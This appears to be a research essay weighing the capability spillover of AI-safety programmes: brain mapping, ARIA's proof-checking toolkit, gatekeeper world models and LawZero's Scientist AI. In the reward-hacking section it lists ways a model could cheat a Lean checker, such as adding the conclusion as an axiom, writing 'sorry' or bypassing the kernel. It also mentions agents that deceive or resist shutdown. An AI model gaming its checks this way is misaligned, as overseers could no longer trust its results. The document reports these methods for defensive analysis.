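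Byrnes expects a complete map of the brain to add only a little to what AI developers could already learn. The connections in an adult cortex are mostly the result of learning, much like the trained parameters of an AI model. Someone who has only a model's parameters cannot easily infer how the developer trained it, and a map of the brain's connections would not easily show how the brain learns. Scientists have also already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, and one project, MICrONS, mapped about a cubic millimetre of it, with more than 500 million synapses.

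Scientists would learn much more about drives from the map. Byrnes says that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain a few thousand small groups of neurons with specialised jobs, such as tracking loneliness, and that researchers carefully study about ten more each year. At that rate, studying 2,000 groups would take 200 years. A map would help researchers choose which groups to study first, but they would still need theories and further experiments to find the ones responsible for compassion. Byrnes would prefer a human map, because our social drives may differ even from those of chimpanzees.

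Byrnes also sees a benefit for emulation. If complete human connectomes were already available when somebody worked out how the brain learns, emulation might arrive at about the same time as other brain-like AI. With secrecy and luck, it might even arrive a few years earlier. But he admits that developers could instead replace the missing pieces with artificial components and have a working AI years before anyone had an emulation. Benson-Tilsen worries about the same kind of gap-filling.

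The slow pace of mapping weakens Byrnes's case. In 2023 he thought it was not crazy to hope for human connectomes in the 2030s. A software engineer from a laboratory that had helped map the fly brain replied that even a mouse connectome within ten years was somewhat optimistic. Byrnes now talks about a basic human map in 2040, or in 2050 or later if money is short. He considers this a reason to start now, since the steps have to be done one after another. But the map will come too late to help if AGI arrives in the next ten years.

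Benson-Tilsen agrees that a map alone would not produce an emulation, and he leans slightly toward believing that mapping could be good. But he points out that a map of the whole brain includes the cortex, and that the human cortex may differ enough from the mouse's to give AI developers new ideas. He also doubts that knowledge of the drives would help alignment much. The two agree that the brain's learning algorithm is the dangerous part, and that a project aiming for a true human emulation would produce dangerous capabilities before it finished. They disagree mainly about how much time they would give up for a better chance of solving alignment.

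The order of the work therefore matters to a funder. A team that maps the hypothalamus and brainstem first could provide most of the alignment benefit that Byrnes describes while revealing little about the cortex. A team that wants to record activity in living brains will be tempted to start with the cortex, because microscopes that can distinguish single cells reach only about a millimetre below the brain's surface.

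### What AI has gained from brain maps so far

Neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI. The basic idea of a neural network came from biology, which also partly inspired convolutional networks, the dominant method in image recognition for years. But some ideas that AI seems to have borrowed from neuroscience in fact passed from AI to neuroscience. Richard Sutton developed temporal-difference learning, an important method in reinforcement learning, nearly ten years before neuroscientists showed that the brain chemical dopamine follows a similar pattern. Benson-Tilsen accepts that neuroscience has contributed little, and thinks this is because the field has not yet progressed very far.

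Since 2025, researchers have tested the usefulness of brain wiring more directly by turning fly connectomes into artificial networks. In *Biological Processing Units*, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025) used the connectome of a fruit fly larva, with about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections. They left every connection unchanged and trained only the parts that fed data in and read answers out. The network classified images slightly better than an ordinary network of matching size whose middle layer was random and untrained. But they did not test a version with shuffled connections, so other networks with sparse connections might have done just as well.

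Yu and colleagues also tested the fly network on chess puzzles. A version with about two million parameters solved 91.7% of them, more than a nine-million-parameter transformer (the type of network behind language models). However, this version searched six moves deep before answering, and a conventional network processed the board before passing it to the fly network, so the result is little evidence of the value of the fly's wiring.

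Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, did compare the fly's wiring with shuffled wiring. They used the new map of the male fly, with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections. They kept only which neurons connect to which, and trained new connection strengths to replace the biological ones. To shuffle the wiring, they reconnected the neurons at random but kept each neuron's number of inputs and outputs the same. One task was to add numbers with sums up to 100. The other was to match each sequence of simulated touches on the fly's legs to the right description.

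The main results of the two papers, apart from chess, were:

| Source | Task | Fly-based network | Comparison network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 98% | 97% (random middle layer) |
| Yu and colleagues | Small colour photographs | 58% | 52% (random middle layer) |
| Cho and colleagues | Addition | 92.8% | 67.9% (shuffled wiring) |
| Cho and colleagues | Matching touches to descriptions | 61.6% | 44.2% (shuffled wiring) |

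Cho and colleagues' results are the best evidence that the fly's wiring contains something useful. In a further test of the description task, the real wiring scored 71.4%, while the best of twenty shuffled versions scored 58.9%. But an ordinary, densely connected network with about the same number of trained connections scored only 8.7%, below the 16.7% expected from guessing. This suggests the set-up suited the dense network badly, so its low score is not evidence that the fly's wiring beats good AI designs.

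Other studies found less benefit from copying the fly's wiring. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) reports that an apparent advantage of fly wiring almost vanished when the comparison network had the same random starting point for training and the same number of connections for each neuron. Cho and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by McAllister and colleagues, in which small pieces of the fly's connectome generally performed about as well as random networks, but did better relative to the amount of wiring they used. The fly's brain had to fit into a tiny head, and the compromises this required may be of little use to chip designers.

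Cho and colleagues' work is a small example of the gap-filling that Benson-Tilsen describes. They took a structure from a fly, trained the rest with ordinary machine learning and got a network that can add but no longer behaves like a fly. The capability gained so far is trivial, since a pocket calculator adds perfectly. A fly also has no cortex, so these experiments cannot settle whether a map of the human cortex would help developers.

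The male fruit fly connectome shows how quickly people use a published brain map. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced it on 3 September. *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (Webb, 2026) reported that by 26 September hundreds of demonstrations contained simulated flies, including one that connected a fly to the video game *Super Mario 64*. The paper by Cho and colleagues followed in October. A safety team that publishes a more useful map should not expect developers to take years to try it.

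### Flourish and the question of replaceability

At least one well-funded company would be among the first to try it. Flourish raised $500 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Amazon founder Jeff Bezos provided about a fifth of it. Other investors included GV, which belongs to Google's parent company, and the healthcare fund Catalio, where one of the larva paper's co-authors works. Flourish wants to build brain-inspired models that use much less power than language models. One of its neuroscientists has said the company will collect data at several scales to help discover the brain's "core algorithm". Benson-Tilsen reports that another group, Astera Neuro, has a similar plan and funding.

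Flourish is good evidence of demand for partial results from the brain. Even some supporters of emulation see such uses as an attraction. Schons, for example, describes emulations as a way to study nature's solutions to computational problems and use them elsewhere. But investors often back ideas that fail, so the investment does not show that the brain has a single core algorithm, or that such an algorithm would improve on current AI.

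Flourish also makes some of a safety project's results more replaceable, because it might eventually find them itself. Fewer than 500 people work specifically on brain emulation, and their funding is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. Flourish alone may have raised more than the field would spend in ten years. Suppose that an emulation project would discover in 2036 how the cortex learns, and that Flourish would have discovered it on its own in 2038. The project would then bring the discovery forward by two years, whereas it might bring it forward by decades if nobody else were looking.

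The calculation changes if Flourish needs the project's data. A published human connectome, or a reliable model of how synapses change, could allow Flourish to make its discovery in 2034, before the safety team makes its own. So the assessor has to consider each output separately:

| Output | Likely use to AI developers | Who else is producing it |
|---|---|---|
| Faster ways to scan brains | Indirect, through the maps they make possible | Several laboratories and companies |
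| Map of the hypothalamus and brainstem | Small | Few people |
| Map of the cortex | Small according to Byrnes; Benson-Tilsen is less sure | Academic groups and Google, so far for small samples |
| Model of neurons' fast electrical signals | Small | Many laboratories, over decades |
| Rules by which neurons learn over hours and days | Possibly large | Few academics, but probably Flourish and Astera Neuro |

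The learning rules are the most worrying output, and a complete emulation needs them. Flourish's interest in them only partly excuses a safety project for looking for them too. As Benson-Tilsen argues, an unusually able and determined team might get further than its competitors and still not finish.

Benson-Tilsen would think differently if Flourish or a similar company had already found the brain's learning algorithms but had not yet turned them into a dangerous AI. An emulation project could then reveal little that was both new and dangerous, and he accepts that it might be worth racing to finish one.

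## Formal verification programmes and AI theorem proving

Nobody knows yet how useful a partial brain emulation would be to AI developers. The usefulness of formal verification is easier to judge, because developers have been training AI systems with proof checkers for several years.

A programme that needs proofs of safety soon runs short of people to write them. Mathematicians skip the obvious steps in ordinary proofs, but a proof checker needs every one. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long. The first complete version in Lean, which Anthropic released in autumn 2026, has 13 million lines, partly because it includes background results that Wiles could cite.

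Proofs about software are also laborious, and the effort has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system, as Ammann points out in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a research programme she directs at the British government agency ARIA. Meanwhile, AI agents can write more code in an hour than a human team used to write in months.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. To show that a power grid will settle down after a disturbance, for example, engineers can look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as the system runs, much as friction drains the energy of a pendulum. Finding one may take an enormous search, but checking that it works takes far less computation. Ammann's programme therefore leaves the search to AI, which can be unreliable because a small, trusted checker will reject its mistakes.

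Such a programme needs AI that is good at finding proofs, and its own checker is an excellent tool for training one.

### How a proof checker trains an AI

In Lean, a theorem is a type and a proof is an object of that type. A small program called the kernel confirms that the object has the right type, so users have to trust only a small amount of code, as *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) explains. People usually build the object with tactics, which are commands such as "use induction" or "rewrite this expression". *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes how this becomes a task for reinforcement learning: the unfinished proof is like a position in a game, and each tactic is a move. Training goes roughly like this:

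1. The developer gives the model a theorem written in Lean.
2. The model proposes a tactic or a whole proof.
3. Lean either reports an error or shows what remains to prove.
4. The model earns a reward of 1 if the kernel accepts the finished proof, and 0 if it does not.
5. Training makes the choices that led to accepted proofs more likely, and the model tries again or moves on to other theorems.

Take the theorem that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. A model might first try this:

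```lean
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  rfl
```

The tactic `rfl` works when the two sides become identical once Lean applies its definitions. Lean defines addition by two rules: n + 0 is n, and n + (k + 1) is (n + k) + 1. These rules would prove n + 0 = n at once, but neither applies to 0 + n while n is unknown. Lean reports an error and the model earns 0. A later attempt might be:

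```lean
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => rw [← Nat.add_assoc, ih]
```

This proof uses induction. The third line deals with n = 0, where `rfl` does work. The last line proves the case for k + 1 from the assumption that 0 + k = k, which is named `ih`. It regroups 0 + (k + 1) as (0 + k) + 1 and then replaces 0 + k with k, so both sides are k + 1. Lean accepts the proof and the model earns 1.

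If the model makes a hundred attempts at a proof and Lean accepts three, training strengthens the choices made in those three, without anyone having to read the attempts. Lightman and colleagues needed people to label steps of reasoning, whereas Lean checks every step automatically, which takes some computing time. But if Lean rejects all hundred attempts, the model has no successful proof to learn from, so developers need a large supply of theorems at many levels of difficulty.

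### Why the reward is hard to cheat

Developers often train AI to program by running its code on test cases. A model meant to learn to sort lists might instead learn to recognise the test lists and print the right answers. This is called reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the task. A proof that the program sorts correctly has to cover every possible list. David Dalrymple, who directed Safeguarded AI before Ammann, gives this as an advantage of proof checkers in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

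Cheating is still possible if the developer is careless. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, tested language models on open mathematical conjectures for the research group Epoch AI, and had to guard against models that might

- prove an easier theorem under the same name;
- redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial;
- add the conclusion as an axiom;
- write `sorry`, which tells Lean to take a missing proof on trust;
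- use commands that bypass the kernel.

Mathematicians like `sorry` because it lets them build on results that nobody has proved yet, as *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains, but a model could use it to skip the whole task. Adamczewski's software compares each submission with a clean copy of the theorem, allows only Lean's three standard axioms and replays every step through a fresh kernel that the model can't access. It also rejects `native_decide`, a command that relies on Lean's much larger compiler instead of the kernel. *h1* (2026), which describes an AI prover, reports that excluding this command removed 35 accepted proofs from nine runs. With these precautions, a model would have to find a flaw in the kernel, the checking software or the barrier around them to get an invalid proof accepted.

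None of this helps if the specification is wrong. Suppose an engineer requires only that a sorting program's output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement, and a model can prove that it does. Other errors are harder to spot. This theorem looks like a guarantee that no customer can overdraw an account:

```lean
theorem never_overdrawn (balance amount : Nat) :
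    balance - amount ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean accepts the theorem only because `Nat` has no negative numbers, so Lean defines 100 − 500 as 0. The theorem holds for withdrawals of any size, so it cannot rule out one that exceeds the balance.

Experts and AI systems make similar mistakes with real mathematics. The h1 prover settled two conjectures about graphs only after someone had corrected their formal statements. Adamczewski thinks at least some of the 492 conjectures in *OEIS Open* probably have faulty statements, and that these are likely easier to resolve. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will increasingly rest on the specifications, and her programme funds tools to help people inspect them.

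Such mistakes harm safety much more than capabilities. A model in training can still learn from proving a mistranslated theorem, but proving that a system meets a mistranslated safety requirement may not protect anyone. AI developers can therefore benefit from proof checkers long before anyone knows how to specify what a safe AI must do.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combines a language model with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning method, applied this kind of training on a large scale. The main obstacle was a shortage of theorems, since people had written relatively little mathematics in Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the team used a version of the Gemini language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. According to *Lectures on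 AI for Mathematics* (2026), the resulting training set had about 80 million formal problems.

AlphaProof searched through possible steps to prove or disprove each problem, so it could train on false statements too. Each success improved its language model, which helped it solve harder problems. This training ran for weeks before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. During the contest, AlphaProof also generated variations of each problem and trained on them until it could solve the original.

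People translated the six contest problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others.

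A successor, AlphaProof Nexus, tackled open research problems. Its language models edit unfinished proofs, use AlphaProof for difficult parts and build on the most promising attempts. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that the system resolved 9 of 353 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

Adamczewski then gave the same 492 conjectures to general-purpose language models with a few simple tools, such as a text editor and a copy of Lean, and a limit of $50 per conjecture:

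| System | Conjectures resolved |
|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% |

The average cost per solution was similar, at roughly $10 or less. The comparison slightly favours the general models, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 came out two to three months after the model inside AlphaProof Nexus. Most of the conjectures had probably also received little attention from mathematicians. Even so, a specialised theorem prover no longer gives its owner much of an advantage. With a budget of $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 of 100 randomly chosen conjectures.

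### Whether proof training helps with anything else

How much training on formal proofs speeds up AI progress depends on transfer, meaning how much the training improves models' reasoning and programming in general. If it made models better only at formal proofs, it would speed up progress very little, because researchers who improve AI spend their time writing ordinary code, choosing experiments and interpreting results.

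Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of one model with equal computing power, one with proof-checker rewards and the other on ordinary mathematics or programming, then comparing them on tasks that neither had practised. Without such results, the question remains open, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is only suggestive.

Companies seem able to do without proof checkers. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad with general reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to check, rather than with formal verification tools. Adamczewski's results suggest that general ability carries over well to Lean. But they do not establish that ability in Lean carries over to other tasks, and companies rarely disclose whether they train their general models on Lean.

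*FormalMATH* (2025) gives some reason to expect limited transfer between informal and formal proof. Models that received a solution in ordinary language did no better at writing the Lean proof than models that reasoned without one, so the two kinds of proof may draw on rather different skills. However, the models were much weaker than today's and might have failed to use the solution for other reasons.

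Anthropic's researchers, however, say that writing Lean seems to help Claude prove new results, because Claude can check a hypothesis along the way, much as it might run a numerical simulation. This benefit comes from using Lean during the work, which anyone can already do, so it does not show that training on Lean makes a model better at other tasks.

Theorem provers could also speed up AI through the theorems they prove. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) describes many results, including a method OpenAI released in October 2026 for multiplying two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps. Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices. But earlier theoretical methods of this kind were faster in practice only for matrices far larger than any AI developers use, so an assessor should not count on a practical gain.

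Transfer to programming seems more likely when the proofs are about programs, because a model that learns to write code and prove it correct is learning to program, though in an unusual way. A safety programme that produces verified software therefore deserves closer scrutiny for this kind of transfer than one that produces theorems about numbers.

### ARIA's open toolkit

ARIA funds one such programme, Safeguarded AI, which began in 2024 and runs until the end of 2027. ARIA has committed £59 million to it, according to the agency's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme's original aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper, a system that would require mathematical evidence of safety. By May 2026 Ammann thought such an agreement was unlikely to come in time, and had turned to making society's software and infrastructure harder to attack. ARIA had also cancelled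 a planned £18 million award for machine-learning research and moved the money to Technical Area 1, the part of the programme that builds tools.

Technical Area 1 is an open-source toolkit for describing a system mathematically, stating what it must do and proving that it does. Ammann wants AI agents to be its main users. Many agents would search for proofs at once, each with its own copy of the database, and a fast checker would run close to the model that proposes the proofs.

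In November 2025 Dalrymple said that ARIA would release the toolkit openly "so frontier AI labs can use it to advance formal reasoning capabilities". He said these companies are eager for new, difficult training tasks, and that verifying a firewall or a cryptographic protocol could be valuable to them. He called the arrangement a win-win. If the next models get better at proving things with ARIA's tools, the tools will be more useful to everyone who wants to verify software. Proof-checker rewards are also harder to hack. This might make models less inclined to cheat, although Dalrymple did not claim that.

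There is a good case for counting this as a harm. Dalrymple describes the gain in capability as a purpose of the release, so nobody can dismiss it as an unlikely side effect. The features that Ammann wants for verification would also help with training, since a faster checker lets a developer run more attempts for the same money. Developers can use the toolkit as soon as it is released, while the public benefits only after someone builds and installs verified systems. Better models would make ARIA's tools more valuable, but if the training transfers, they would also be better at whatever else their owners use them for.

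The change of aim from a gatekeeper to verified infrastructure makes the trade-off between safety and capabilities less favourable than it was in 2024. A gatekeeper could have protected people from a dangerous AI directly, while verified infrastructure mostly limits the damage. AI companies would still benefit from the tools as much as before, or more now that ARIA has put extra money into them.

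Dalrymple's best defence is that he expects many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon by default. If he is right, the toolkit can do little harm by advancing them, but also little good, which weakens the claim of a win-win. ARIA's position is most convincing if the toolkit changes what companies train on without much changing how fast they progress. For example, a company that trains a model for a month on verified software instead of test-based programming might make it better at securing software without making it more capable overall.

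The toolkit's parts differ a good deal in how well they fit that description. The following ratings are estimates:

| Output | Likely use to AI developers | Protective value by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Fast proof checking for many agents | Moderate, for training and for research mathematics | None until someone verifies something |
| Worked examples, such as a verified firewall | Moderate, as training tasks | High if operators install it |
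| Languages for modelling physical systems | Small | Small at first |
| Tools that help people inspect specifications | Small | Moderate, since wrong specifications defeat proofs |

### What the theorem provers of 2026 owe to safety work

ARIA's toolkit can speed up theorem proving only if AI companies would otherwise have had to wait for something like it. The companies' results in autumn 2026 suggest that the wait would have been short.

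On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof some 88 hours after work began. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean. Lean confirmed a proof that was already finished, although the model that found it may have trained on Lean earlier. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, some of them with Lean versions. Fortnow notes that OpenAI's AI had solved under 10% of the problems it tried. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recounts that in November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers,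 with 17.4 million lines of Lean.

A few days later both companies proved that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about how hard it is to compute certain formulas. For a two-by-two matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. On larger matrices, too, the two differ only in their plus and minus signs. Computers can find the determinant quickly, but nobody knew a fast way to find the permanent. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that no method built from additions and multiplications could compute the permanent of an n-by-n matrix in a number of steps that grows only as a power of n.

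Anthropic's proof shows that any such method needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps for large n, where c is a positive constant. This bound grows faster than any fixed power of n, because n^k equals 2^(k log n) (with logarithms to base 2) and c(log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds k log n for any k. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a Computational Complexity post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, calls this the most important result in its field so far this year. OpenAI published a proof with a slightly weaker bound later the same day. Both proofs came with Lean versions, and Aaronson (2026) says in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that these certify the proofs well beyond what a journal would normally demand.

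On the same day, two competitors each proved a conjecture that was more than forty years old, so the world would have had the result even if one of them had been unable to prove it. By then a safety programme could have added little to AI's general ability to prove theorems.

AI theorem-proving systems rely heavily on verification research, but AI safety funders paid for little of the research they are known to use. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that Leonardo de Moura created Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove code correct. Mathematicians later used it to check difficult proofs, and volunteers built Mathlib, its main library of formal mathematics. Google DeepMind says AlphaProof would have been impossible without the contributors to Lean and Mathlib. Anthropic credits Lean, Mathlib and a platform from Columbia University for its proof of Fermat's Last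 Theorem, and a British research council supported the earlier effort to formalise the theorem. OpenAI's account of Navier–Stokes mentions no safety-funded tool. Companies do not list everything they use in training, so safety-funded work may have contributed without being disclosed.

Lean's history should still worry a cautious funder. A tool for checking code became a way to train AI, and AlphaProof's Olympiad result came eleven years after Lean's first version. An assessor in 2013 would probably have concluded that no AI developer could use Lean. But AI developers might have used other proof checkers instead, such as Rocq and Agda, which limits how much of the later progress anyone can attribute to Lean.

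Anthropic's work on Fermat's theorem also shows that better tools can greatly increase what a given model achieves. In the early attempts, Claude's agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the researchers switched to Columbia's Prove2Me platform, which tracks how theorems depend on one another, compiles proofs faster and helps agents find earlier results. Dozens of agents then finished in 11 days what mathematicians had expected to take years. ARIA is paying for similar features, so its toolkit could have mattered if it had come earlier, but Columbia's group built Prove2Me first, for use in mathematics.

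Verified software may be less replaceable than verified mathematics, because proofs about programs involve many tedious details that mathematicians usually ignore. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a well-known proof about randomised algorithms. Claude could formalise the clever part without much trouble, but showing in Lean that a simple combination of operations runs in a reasonable time was very complicated, though the original account had omitted this step as obvious. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the verification company Galois, likewise reports surprising successes and interesting failures with a general coding agent. These difficulties may not last. *Complexity and Lean* used one result as an example of what was missing, but OpenAI released a Lean proof of it before the post appeared.

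### The defensive value of verified software

The best evidence that verified software can resist attack comes from HACMS, a programme that the American military research agency DARPA ran about a decade ago. Ammann reports that its verified components, including the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system), withstood sustained attack by professional testers on real systems, among them a helicopter. The obstacle was the labour of writing the proofs, which AI can now reduce.

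Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems once used dedicated wires, but many of their connections now run over the internet, where more people can attack them with the help of AI. Such a firewall would protect its users even if every other part of Safeguarded AI failed. ARIA's present aims therefore avoid much of the danger of a half-finished moonshot. The original plan carried more of this danger, because a gatekeeper protects nobody until AI developers agree to use it.

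A proof about a firewall covers only the properties in its specification, and it assumes that the hardware behaves as the engineers described. An attacker can still steal a password or bribe an employee. A firewall also doesn't change an AI system's goals or prevent the harm the system could do with access its owner had granted. Operators of old equipment may take years to install anything new.

Even with those limits, the defensive value probably outweighs the spillover in ARIA's case. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to improve theorem proving themselves, and much weaker ones to pay for secure equipment in a water plant. The judgement would change if training on verified programs made models much better at programming in general, because ARIA would then be giving developers training tasks that are still fairly scarce. ARIA could test this before releasing its largest collections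 of examples, by training a small open model on some of them and checking how well it writes ordinary code.

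## World models built for safety and used for planning

ARIA's original gatekeeper needed a world model as well as a proof checker. Engineers can't prove that a plan for running a power grid is safe without a world model of the grid. The gatekeeper would use this model to predict the effects of each proposed action and block any action whose risk of harm was too high. A planner could use the same predictions to choose its actions.

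### One set of predictions, two choices

Suppose an AI system has three possible actions. The world model predicts how much each would earn for the system's owner, and how likely each is to cause harm:

| Action | Payoff | Risk of harm | Within a 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5% | No |
| B | 7 | 0.5% | Yes |
| C | 3 | 0.1% | Yes |

A gatekeeper with a 1% risk limit blocks A, so the system picks B, which has the higher payoff of the two that remain. Without the gatekeeper, the system picks A. The world model makes the same predictions in both cases. The safety comes from a separate step that compares the risk with the limit, and anyone who has the world model can leave that step out.

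An owner who cares about harm might still leave it out. Choosing A over B adds 3 to the payoff and 4.5 percentage points to the risk of harm, so A looks better to anyone who counts the harm as a loss of less than 3 / 0.045, or about 67. The owner may well count it that low if most of the harm would fall on other people.

Errors in the model do more damage to the gatekeeper than to the planner. If the model put A's risk at 0.8% instead of 5%, the gatekeeper would let A through, while a planner that looks only at payoffs would choose A at either risk. Rare disasters are also harder to predict than everyday results, because the data contain few of them. A half-finished world model is therefore likely to be good enough for planning before it is good enough for safety. Ammann wants software that compares incoming observations with the model while a system runs and warns people when the two disagree.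 This would catch some of these errors.

The model's scope matters too. A model of a power grid helps only people who want to run or attack a grid, while a model that could predict the effects of almost any action would help an AI with almost anything. ARIA wanted a separate model for each application, but the AI that helped build them would have been general-purpose.

### The machine-learning award ARIA planned

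ARIA invited proposals in April 2025 for Technical Area 2, the machine-learning part of Safeguarded AI. Up to five teams would share £1 million to prepare full plans, and one non-profit organisation would then receive £18 million for work in 2026 and 2027. That organisation would further train copies of an existing leading AI model for different jobs. ARIA hoped to disprove the claim that AI with proven safety could never compete commercially, so it wanted systems that outperformed ordinary AI agents and were more reliable. It described the work as having a "potential dual-use nature", meaning that people could also use the results to do harm, and set strict security terms for the winner.

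The award had four technical objectives:

- World-modelling meant training AI to help experts turn their knowledge into a mathematical model. People had to be able to inspect the model, and it had to predict the effects of any relevant action and show how uncertain it was.
- Coherent reasoning meant drawing correct conclusions from the model quickly. Exact calculation is often too slow, so neural networks would approximate the answer or guide a search for it.
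- Safety verification meant showing that an action met the safety specification. This could be a formal proof or an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification.
- Policy training meant training an AI to do a task well, with a guarantee of safety over a limited period. A more cautious backup policy would take over if verification failed.

ARIA called these objectives interdependent and told applicants not to tackle them separately or in sequence. That is sensible advice for anyone building a gatekeeper, but an AI developer doesn't need all four. The ratings below are estimates of what each would be worth alone:

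| Objective | Use to AI developers | Protective value |
|---|---|---|
| World-modelling | Moderate, or large if the method works in many fields | Small, since people can inspect the model but nothing blocks a bad action |
| Coherent reasoning | Large, since almost any AI system could use it | None |
| Safety verification | Small without a world model | None without a world model and a specification |
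| Policy training | Large, since it produces an AI that does the task | Small, from the backup policy |

World-modelling and coherent reasoning would already make a good planner. Safety verification is the only objective that developers would have little use for, and it depends on the world model. If the project had run out of money halfway, it could easily have produced a better planner without a gatekeeper.

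ARIA also required applicants to measure how well ready-made tools already did on each objective, and to forecast how the scores would change over two years given both their own work and general progress in AI. Other funders could copy this requirement. The gap between the forecasts with and without the project is an estimate of what the project would add.

### What the cancellation shows

ARIA never made the £18 million award. In an interview that ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple said a dedicated team now seemed much less valuable because he expected many of the capabilities "to come online soon by default". The last four or five leading models had exceeded his expectations, as had their results in tests by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. When he told colleagues that ARIA would probably reject every applicant, its chief technology officer asked why they did not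 stop immediately, and they did.

This is fairly good evidence that much of the work was replaceable. ARIA had reasons to carry on, since it had set the money aside and already paid teams to prepare plans, but it still concluded that others would soon do much of it. If they did so before the end of 2027, the award could have brought those capabilities forward by at most two years, and probably by much less.

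However, ARIA was relying on a forecast, and its evidence was indirect. The METR results that Dalrymple cited concern software research, but the award also covered modelling physical systems. He referred to "many" capabilities without specifying which objectives he meant, and "soon" could mean six months or two years. ARIA had also warned from the start that it might fund nobody if no team inspired enough confidence, so doubts about the applicants may have contributed.

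Other groups are probably more likely to take up some of the four objectives than others. Companies will pay for better planning because they can sell it, but they have less reason to pay for a reliable upper limit on the harm their agents might do to strangers. Ordinary progress could therefore supply everything a planner needs without anyone building the gatekeeper. In that case, the cancellation did little to prevent a speed-up in capabilities, but it may have prevented some safety work that nobody else would do. ARIA now offers funding for security software with machine-checked proofs, which would not fill this gap.

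### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, was ARIA's scientific director for the programme and was also working on a more general world model. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues blame the worst dangers of AI on agency, because a system that pursues goals may deceive people or resist being switched off. They propose a Scientist AI, which would try to understand the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities.

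Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 to build it. The main component of its current design is the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the answer might be 0.05. The design has four steps to keep unwanted goals out:

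1. Separate facts from claims. People write text to persuade, please and deceive, and a model that imitates the text may pick up their aims. LawZero would label measurements, proofs and the results of running code as facts, and record almost everything else as something that somebody said. The Predictor would learn as a fact that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun goes round the Earth, but would have to judge for itself whether it does.
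2. Train the Predictor to explain a fixed set of data. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach from the same evidence and starting assumptions.
3. Never reward it for the consequences of its answers. A footballer could make an accurate prediction that Brazil will lose by playing badly for Brazil. Without any reward for such results, training gives the Predictor no reason to learn the same trick.
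4. Check each answer before releasing it. Separate software asks the Predictor how likely some specified harm is if the system gives the answer, and how likely it is if the system stays silent.

For the last step, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares the two risks using log-odds, which for a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 30% chance of harm if the system answers and a 1% chance if it doesn't. Answering would then raise the log-odds by ln(0.3 / 0.7) − ln(0.01 / 0.99), or about 3.7. The system stays silent if the rise reaches a chosen threshold. Log-odds are sensitive to small risks, so an increase from 0.01% to 0.1% counts as a rise of 2.3, although a simple 1% limit would ignore it.

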